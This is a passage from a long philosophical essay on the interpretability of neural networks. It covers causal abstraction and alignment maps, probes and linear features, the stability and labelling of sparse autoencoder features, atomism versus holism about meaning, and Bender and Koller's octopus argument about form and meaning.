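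But in such an intervention, the decoding φ⁻¹ performs the comparison in step 3 of the algorithm, and the circuit never does. Suppose B₂ is 0 in the base run and a researcher replaces B₁ with 0 from a source run. To translate this change back to the original circuit, φ⁻¹ compares the two values and, since they are equal, sets D₂ to 1. The circuit then copies the 1.

Geiger and colleagues point out that no set of states of this circuit can be the vehicle for "the first two shapes are the same". The vehicle would have to be an operation on the circuit that has the right effects. They also expect many readers to feel that this circuit does not really carry out the three-step algorithm. That feeling seems right, but the definition of causal abstraction supports it only if the definition excludes recodings like this one.

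### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable recoding nearly always exists. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs could be written in a single, possibly endless, list, as finite texts can.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, for each possible output there are activations that lead to it.
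4. The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network if φ can be any invertible function and interventions use only values that some run could produce.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. By the second assumption, the activations at a layer determine the input, which determines every value the algorithm would compute. So φ can put the value of B₁ in one neuron and everything else in the spare ones. After an exchange, the encoded activations may be a combination that no input produces. By the third assumption, some ordinary activations will always make the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires, and φ⁻¹ selects activations of this kind. The map has to contain complete information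 about both the network and the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, satisfies the second with probability 1 if rounding is ignored. The third can fail because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for some tokens ever to be the most probable.

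The theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument about the rock, because the recoded network also behaves correctly under interventions. Chalmers required correct behavior under interventions, but he also required a separate physical region for each component. Researchers who use alignment maps had good reason to drop the second requirement, since trained networks spread information over many neurons, but they still need to work out what should replace it.

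### Untrained networks that pass the test

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different kinds. They began with a small network that compares pairs of vectors and is correct more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the accuracy of the three-step algorithm was high in the early layers but fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons take place early in the network. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the choice of map.

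They then tried the same network before training, when its weights were random. The most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

One algorithm did not fit with any kind of map Sutter and colleagues used. It copies the first object and then computes the answer from the copy and the other three objects. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing between two answers would give. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, and further tests suggested that the activations contain the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues concluded that their maps were not flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues take the failure as a sign of how complex the maps in the theorem would have to be.

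Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used a task called *indirect object identification*, in which a model has to complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, this algorithm could be aligned perfectly with all the models before training, when their weights were random. After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task. The algorithm could still be aligned with the two smaller models, though less accurately than before training.

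The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect alignment at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not explain the high scores of the random models and the two smallest trained ones, which do not solve it. Those scores are an experimental finding, and they are worrying because if a model cannot choose the right name, most of the ability to choose it must come from the map. A random network still passes on information about the text, and a flexible map can learn to extract the order of the names from it and then find activations that produce the required answer.

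The maps worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorised the training examples, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task. A high score from a flexible map is therefore very weak evidence that a network uses an algorithm, and a high score from a linear map should be compared with the network's accuracy without the map.

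### The older dispute about probes

Researchers who use probes had already faced this problem. If a probe can predict parts of speech from activations, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to infer them from other information, such as each word's identity. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the same kind of probe on random labels. A probe that does well on those is flexible enough to memorise, so its success with real labels is weaker evidence about what the network represents. Others measured how accuracy increases with a probe's complexity, or how briefly the labels can be described given the activations.

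Tiago Pimentel, later one of Sutter's co-authors, took the opposite side with colleagues in 2020. They argued that to measure how much information the activations carry, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They are right about how to measure information, but a layer that gives every text different activations carries all the information in the text. Yetman's first condition for representation, that a state carry information about what it represents, therefore excludes hardly anything. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled the dispute.

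In 2024 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never included the states in between. A probe could predict these intermediate states from the model's activations. However, the probe might have computed the states itself from the program's tokens. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the tokens rather than the kind of probe, for example by treating the command for turning right as some other action. They then trained new probes to predict the states that would result. If the probes were computing the states themselves, they should have done about as well with the new meanings as with the old. The new probes did considerably worse, which suggests that the activations already reflected the original meanings.

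This control is better than random labels because the altered meanings are as systematic as the originals. But it can rule out only meanings that give the states a different structure. Suppose we swap "turn left" and "turn right" and replace every starting grid with its mirror image. Each program then produces the mirror image of its original result, and a probe could read the new states as easily as the old ones by relabelling the squares. As with Tom, Sam and Ann, the test cannot detect a systematic permutation.

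### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are inclined to accept its consequence. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Even a very complicated map gives a researcher complete control, in principle, over the behaviour that the algorithm describes. So a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm, but the fact that it does may explain very little.

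An explanation usually has to cover more than the cases already observed. Suppose a child has solved the comparison task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and understands the directions up and down, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. This requires the state that corresponds to B₂ to respond to matching arrows as it did to matching faces. We have no reason to expect that if the researcher's map doesn't reflect how the system works. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on unfamiliar names, as this reply predicts.

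A study of the language model Llama 3.1 8B shows how such predictions can decide between two algorithms. The model's activations arrange the months in a circle, which suggests that it might find the month six months after August by moving six places round the circle. It could instead add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used distributed alignment search with linear maps to test which method it uses.

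They first located the parts of the activations that carry the month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP step of layer 18, swapping the month between two questions changed the answer as predicted almost every time. Just after that step, the success rate of this swap fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer itself began to work. This suggested that the model combines the month and the number of months in that step.

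Next, the researchers copied activations between tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such copying produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 have the same answer, March, but they produced different numbers after copying, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position on a twelve-month circle. The model answered some month questions incorrectly, such as those about twenty months after October, but copying from these questions still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

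Finally, Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on addition and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only when they exaggerated the changes tenfold, so the probes probably did not capture everything relevant. A circle for the answer became reliably readable at the end of the question only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The circular pattern was real, but the model did not use it for the calculation it seemed to suggest.

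These results are much better evidence for an algorithm than a high score on one task, because a map fitted to sums was never fitted to months. Whether such a prediction succeeds is a fact about the system, but researchers decide which new cases matter, and they may disagree about which cases belong to the task. Someone who cares only about the names Juana and Kristi could be satisfied with a map that fails on every other name. The standard for generalization therefore comes partly from the people who want the explanation.

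### Linear maps

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the theorem, and much of the work on language models does so. The restriction would be arbitrary if the only reason for it were that linear maps are easy to train. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a reason based on how transformers are built. Attention passes information from one position to another through a linear map, and another linear map turns the final activations into scores for the next token. If such a map reads a feature from the activations h, it computes

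$$o = w^{\top} h$$

for some fixed list of weights w. Two contexts that give the same value of o can differ only in directions that w ignores. Everything that this reading uses therefore lies along one direction, and that direction is the same in every context.

The argument is valid but proves less than the title suggests, because Saurez and colleagues define the features it covers as ones that a linear map can read. It doesn't show that all the features a model uses are of this kind. The MLP steps are nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear map can't read.

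An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports the connection with the architecture. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output with a nonlinear one. In some runs the transformer was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20%. In other runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a network with a nonlinear output can develop linear structure but does not need it.

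They also tested a bolder prediction, that the activations for the word "France" give the direction for France in phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, 86% to 98% of attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step), depending on the kind of class, matched a word more closely with descriptions of the right class than with descriptions of other classes. The definition of a feature did not guarantee this result.

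Linearity is therefore a property of the system where later components read linearly, but part of the interpretation where researchers only assume it for convenience. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss part of what those networks do.

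This gives the constitution view some support, because which activations count as the same feature depends partly on how later layers use them. But one can describe that use in terms of the weights w, without mentioning France. A defender of the interpretation view can accept that use determines what the features are and still hold that interpretation assigns their contents afterwards.

### Simplicity and error

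Another way to exclude contrived maps is to prefer simple ones, but a simpler map often requires a more complicated algorithm, and vice versa. A complicated enough map can match a network to almost any simple algorithm, while the map that changes nothing matches the network to itself, which is about as complicated as an algorithm could be. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy once nonlinear maps are allowed. Simplicity also depends on which operations one treats as basic. A rotation is simple to describe in terms of vectors, but describing it neuron by neuron takes a long list of weights. Lewis's account of natural properties has a similar difficulty.

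Simplicity is therefore primarily a property of the interpretation. It is evidence about the system only when combined with a claim about how the system was formed. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. If networks generally do this, training is more likely to have produced a short algorithm than a long one. This reasoning does not apply to the untrained Pythia models, which is a further reason to doubt that they contain the algorithm for choosing names.

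Saying that a network has made a mistake may also require a preference for simplicity. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. The three-step algorithm does not fit this network perfectly, but the same algorithm with an exception for that pair does. Under the second description, the network made no mistake. A researcher can say that the network *misrepresented* the pair as matching only by preferring the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that something in the larger system could justify this preference, such as a process that treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. Without such a process, the error seems to exist only relative to the description the researcher has chosen. Yetman's account avoids the problem because it does not require that misrepresentation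 be possible.

### When two interpretations are the same

Several algorithms may fit the same network even after someone has chosen a class of maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many algorithms can align with one network, and one algorithm with different parts of it. Some of these algorithms may be competing explanations of the network, and others may differ only in wording.

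*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a criterion for telling these cases apart. Two interpretations are equivalent if and only if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper uses this criterion to compare two networks without first identifying the algorithm either one uses.

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should still implement the same algorithm.
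2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than the other network is.
4. Repeat with many variants. If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time. The score is then close to 1. If the variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0.

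Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm received high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks, so the scores also reflected the broader similarity among sorting algorithms. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of the individual components had also found that the two families solve the task differently.

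The criterion still requires restricting alignment maps, because the maps determine which networks implement an interpretation. If every map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly any suitable network implements any algorithm for the task, so all those algorithms are equivalent under the criterion. If only one map is allowed and the interpretation describes every detail of a network, hardly any other network will implement it. Sun and Toneva accept this dependence and define equivalence relative to a class of maps.

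Their criterion identifies an algorithm by the networks that implement it, much as closure identified words by the contexts they fit. Two algorithms that look equivalent across one set of networks may turn out to be different when a new network implements only one of them, just as a new context can distinguish two words.

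## Whether a feature has its meaning alone or through its relations

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing an algorithm to look for, which they must do to use an alignment map. The autoencoder splits a language model's activations into thousands or millions of features, and another language model then writes a label for each one, such as "references to salt in various contexts". This procedure treats each feature as having a meaning on its own. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether words do, and the same disagreement now applies to features.

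### How a feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder is a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Researchers run text through a language model, record the activations h at one point and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{e}h + b_{e}), \qquad \hat h = W_{d}z + b_{d}$$

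The first step turns h into a long list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets many of these numbers to zero. The second step multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of W_d, by its number and adds the results. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by α, penalizes the use of features. Without the penalty, a network this wide could copy its input. A newer type, TopK, keeps only the k largest numbers in z and needs no penalty. Neither type uses information about what a feature means.

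The features are labelled afterwards. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which an *explainer* model reads the passages where a feature was most active and writes a description. An *evaluator* model then uses the description to guess whether the feature is active in other passages, and the label is scored by how often those guesses are right. A separate test measures whether the description fits what the language model writes when researchers amplify the feature.

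A labelled dictionary works much like an interpretation function, pairing each direction with one meaning. Because it gives meanings as English phrases, it is closer to the translations in Tarski's 1933 definition than to an assignment of objects. It also covers only the basic symbols. Montague's condition would require an operation on meanings that matches the addition of directions, but no rule gives the meaning of "salt" at strength 3 plus "legal contexts" at strength 1.

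### Atomism and holism

According to *atomism*, each expression has its meaning independently of all others. According to *holism*, an expression means what it does because of its relations to all or many of the other expressions in the language. Atomism fits the interpretation view easily, because one can assign an object to "Tom" without deciding what "Ann" refers to. Holism is closer to the constitution view but does not imply it, because a holist could think that relations fix the meanings of symbols already identified by their shapes.

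Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks which account fits the way language models represent meaning. Grindrod and two colleagues had previously argued that holism does. These models place words with similar meanings near each other in a space, and researchers treat two such spaces as agreeing about a word if its nearest neighbours are the same in both. A word's meaning therefore seems to consist in its distances from other words rather than in its coordinates.

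Words may instead get their meanings from a stock of basic features, which would make their distances from one another a side effect. "King", for example, might get its meaning from components such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*.

Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that features need not be parts of meaning just because the autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding them together. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild the words from a stock of them, but a strip would not be part of any word's meaning.

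Grindrod examines which features of a small model contribute to the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four contribute noticeably. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", and the others respond to "-ing" endings, to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs connected with the body. The "grow" feature carries nearly all of the word's meaning, while the rest mostly concern its grammar and surroundings. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B includes features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries, aviation regulations and a keyword in programming code. These are far too specific to be the components of other meanings.

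Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. One has 34 million features, many more than there are words, so its features need not capture what different meanings have in common. Training also favors using few features at once, so a dictionary with a feature for the name "Lily" may replace *women's names* with *women's names other than "Lily"*, which keeps both features from being active together.

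Grindrod concludes that features are additional items alongside words, not components of word meanings. Like words, features lie near others with similar meanings, so on this view holism survives. This conclusion requires features to be separate, countable items. It is not obvious that they are, because features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

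The argument against components is persuasive, although it rests on small samples. The argument for holism is weaker, since features that each have their meaning independently could still lie near each other because those meanings are similar. Grindrod also admits that the method suggests atomism, since it produces a "flat dictionary" with little information about how the entries are related.

The two views nevertheless lead to different expectations. If features have their meanings one at a time and autoencoders find them, the same features should turn up in every training run and in dictionaries of different sizes. A good label should be enough to predict both when a feature is active and what it does. If relations fix meaning, a feature should change when the rest of the dictionary does, and a list of labels should leave out part of that meaning. These expectations are loose, because an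 atomist can attribute a failed prediction to the autoencoder, and a holist can accept stable features if their relations are stable too.

### Whether the same features come back

For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features.

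Gerasimov and colleagues studied this in more detail by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and the same data in the same order. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that figure. About half reappeared almost always, and a tenth almost never. These proportions depended on the type of autoencoder.

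| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK with several limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training did not solve the problem. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features almost never reappeared.

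The unstable features were less important, since removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their labels but only 11% of the labels for stable features.

Unstable features from different runs lay largely in the same low-dimensional region of the activation space, so they were not random either. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

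*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies a more basic limit, which is that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Closure likewise could not separate "cat" from "dog" until a new context distinguished them.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *Position*. They found that TopK dictionaries can reach a consistency of 0.80 if researchers choose the design carefully, and that more consistent features had more similar labels. The 0.80 is based on correlations between matched features, so it is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is a share of features.

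Changing the size of the dictionary causes a different kind of instability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Others duplicated what it already had. Several of these duplicates each resembled more than one feature in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

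Features get merged because this lowers the penalty. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose that every feature direction has length 1, that colour directions are perpendicular to shape directions, and that the activation for a blue square is the sum of *blue* and *square*. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs this activation perfectly with two active features, whose numbers add up to 2. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, reconstructs it equally well with only *blue square*, whose number is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

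This also happens in real dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that there may be no single correct list of features, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

These results count against the simplest version of atomism, in which an autoencoder recovers a fixed list of vehicles. At least half of the GPT-2 features recur reliably, so they are not artefacts of the random starting weights. But what a feature covers can depend on which others are in the dictionary, as with the feature for women's names other than "Lily". This resembles Saussure's claim that a unit depends on its contrasts with other units. However, training selects features for how well they together reconstruct numbers, and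 meaning plays no part in that selection, so the result is compatible with the interpretation view.

### What a label predicts

Labels often predict activation well, but a good score is weaker evidence than it looks. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the features were stable across runs, yet their labels could still score highly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that autoencoders with partly random components came close to fully trained ones at isolating concepts such as sentiment in single features, and at some kinds of causal editing.

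A label can also be accurate without being specific. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written for 722 features of two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. They labeled 101 features "plural nouns". Some of these were active mainly in scientific texts, others in algebra, and at least one in several languages. An interpretation function may give many symbols the same meaning, so shared labels do not refute atomism. Features in different layers or models may also play the same role. But the experts' notes suggest that the short labels often omitted real differences.

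Predicting the effects of an intervention is harder still. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that matched a given concept. Several agents found features that separated relevant from irrelevant texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features could steer the model reliably. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selected features that were more active in helpful responses than in harmful ones. Amplifying features from its own type of autoencoder improved the response in 62.5% of comparisons. Amplifying features from a TopK autoencoder improved the response in only 26% and usually made it worse.

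*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that a feature's label can correctly describe when the feature is active but mislead about the effects of changing it. One feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model denied having feelings or experiences as an AI. Without any intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Moderately suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimers with a collective "we".

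They also suppressed three features of the Qwen model together, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. With all three suppressed, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre kept their sentence structure but lost their content, with placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been. By a strict test, 7 of 72 texts contained such placeholders. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced them in only 6 of 2,400.

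Nobody could have used those three labels to predict the damage to the recipes. This fits holism, because what each feature contributes depends on whether the others are available. An atomist can reply that the features have separate meanings and that the model can use any of them as a backup for the others. This is a reasonable reply, but an atomist who gives it concedes that a list of meanings does not explain how the features work together.

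### What relations add

Some studies look for information in the relations between features. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes three features that together predict a fourth. The fourth is active in only 11%, 38% and 5% of the places where the first, second and third are active. But all three are active in more than 90% of the places where the fourth is, and the combination identifies those places much more precisely than any one of the three does.

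*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) connects features that tend to be active in the same sentences of a textbook. The resulting graph reflects the book's chapters and distinguishes the four subchapters on the respiratory system, although the method was not given these divisions. A flat list of the same features does not show them. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares features by the words that occur together around their activations. On a small artificial corpus, this revealed families of features, such as those for code-like templates, that comparing the features' directions did not reveal.

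Relations between features carry information that labels omit. But as with words and their contexts, this does not show that the relations fix meaning. A textbook chapter that discusses lungs and breathing would make both features active together even if each had its meaning alone.

Relations between words raise a difficulty for Grindrod's version of holism. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, and 1,000 unrelated pairs, from the lexical database WordNet. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained linear probes to identify the relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy at the best layer was 98% for opposites and 74% for synonyms. It was 84% when the second word was more specific than the first, as in "dog" and "beagle", and 75% when it was more general.

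Yet in the model's middle layers, opposites were about as close to each other as synonyms were. So a network that records only the distances between words cannot distinguish "happy" and "sad" from "happy" and "joyful". A holist needs other relations, perhaps the inferential ones that Sellars and Brandom describe. The activations do contain information about such relations, but it is not concentrated in single features. For each relation, Diera and Scherp used the 256 features that mattered most to the probe. Adding the features for opposites to unrelated pairs increased the share that the probe classed as opposites by 79 percentage points. Removing them from pairs of opposites changed the probe's answer from right to wrong 62% of the time. These effects on the probe do not establish that the model uses the features in the same way when it writes.

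### Structured labels and new words

Part of the trouble may be that labels are written in English. Boggust and colleagues propose writing them in a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". A label can combine these in sequence or as alternatives, or restrict them to a context. The field for colours in a political context fits a feature that responds to "Green Party" but not to "green apple", while the string "color" is too narrow for it.

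They tested these *semantic regexes* on 100 features from each layer of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The structured labels were shown to be no worse than English ones on several measures, and performed about as well on the rest. The structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two common ways of writing labels in English. For example, where an English label was a long sentence about a sequence "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", the structured label specified the string "54".

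A structured label has a syntax and a compositional meaning, so it is easier to compare with other labels. Features that behave alike are more likely to get the same label, which helps in finding duplicates but increases the label sharing that worries McCann. Each label still describes one feature's response to text and leaves out that feature's relations to others.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the more radical proposal of coining new words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, researchers have extracted unfamiliar strategies from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Calling part of a network a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they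 still have to find out what it tracks.

Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the language model Gemma, training only the new words' vectors on pairs of better and worse responses. Gemma never produced a response of 600 to 1,000 words when the prompt asked for that length with the ordinary verb "ensure", but it did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure". Another new word made its answers more varied. Gemma nearly always gave 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, but it gave many more numbers with the new word. A third word stood for whatever Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were supposed to be "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those that were supposed to be "extremely not" good.

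Hewitt and colleagues started with a use and trained a vector to support it, whereas researchers using autoencoders find a direction first and then ask what it means. The vector works only in combination with the words Gemma already had, including "not", which did not appear with the third word in training. Of the methods discussed here, this is the closest to what the constitution view describes, although one could still write the vector down without mentioning its use.

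The title of their paper is stronger than their argument supports. They answer the objection that existing words are enough by saying that a long description may well be possible for any concept, but that short words are easier to use and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". This shows that existing vocabulary is inconvenient, but not that it is inadequate. They also use ordinary English to explain what Gemma rates as a good answer, calling it effusive and saying that it uses rich language. A new word can stop people from assuming too much, but someone still has to explain it.

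### Labels as approximations

One can accept most of these criticisms and still defend labels. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis about how a feature behaves. A few examples in which the feature is active are weak evidence for the label. Correct predictions about new passages are stronger evidence, and the best tests use difficult cases. For "plural nouns", these could include the plural "sheep", which has no "s", and the singular "bus", which ends in one. They also note that a feature can recur in every dictionary and still have the wrong label.

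Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one. Similarly, a small dictionary of features might be best for one purpose and a large one for another. A label is good if it helps people predict and change what the model does. Paulo and Belrose likewise describe features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

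On this account, "AI self-disclaimer" may be a good label for the Qwen feature, because it describes when the feature is active in ordinary use. The philosopher's voice appeared only after researchers added a vector about a third as long as a typical activation, a change the model might never produce by itself. Like any other approximation, a label that is accurate within a certain range is useful as long as its users know the range.

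Features still have to be compared with the alternatives to show that they are useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment that steered which language Llama 3.1 8B replied in. A direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one based on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap. And since the dictionary has no rule for combining its entries, even accurate labels are little help in predicting what will happen when several features change at once, as the soup recipe shows.

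## Whether relations among words can reach the world

Researchers who know how a model's features relate to one another still have to explain what any one feature is about. A model trained only on text learns how the word "Paris" is used with other words, without any contact with the city. Some researchers conclude that nothing inside such a model can be about Paris, and the best-known argument for this conclusion is a thought experiment about an octopus.

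### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

between the set E of expressions and the set I of *communicative intents*, the purposes for which people use them. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Listeners do this by combining what they know about the situation with the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Bender and Koller assume that conventional meanings have interpretations, such as a way of testing sentences for truth. Both intents and interpretations connect language to something outside it, though this can be a bank account or an imaginary world.

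In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English, but it detects patterns well enough to learn to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about similar things. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

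The argument behind the story is short:

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

The story also implies a prediction about behaviour, which has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question about the bear in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible answers to such questions. This counts only partly against the argument, because companies also train many of these models on images and on people's ratings of their answers. The argument could also hold even if the prediction is false. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from unrelated texts in two languages. They write that if these programs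 became as accurate as other translation programs, their argument would imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could likewise argue that giving sensible advice about bears does not require understanding.

The phrase "only form" is hard to apply, as another of their examples shows. They imagine a model that has learned from all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. Colleagues objected that such code includes unit tests, which state the correct output for an input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner equipped to recognise and interpret these tests has more than form. By this standard, the model that Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained on robot programs also had more than form, because its training text showed the grid before and after each program ran. But ordinary English text also contains puzzles with their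 solutions and questions with their answers, so it is unclear how much real text counts as only form.

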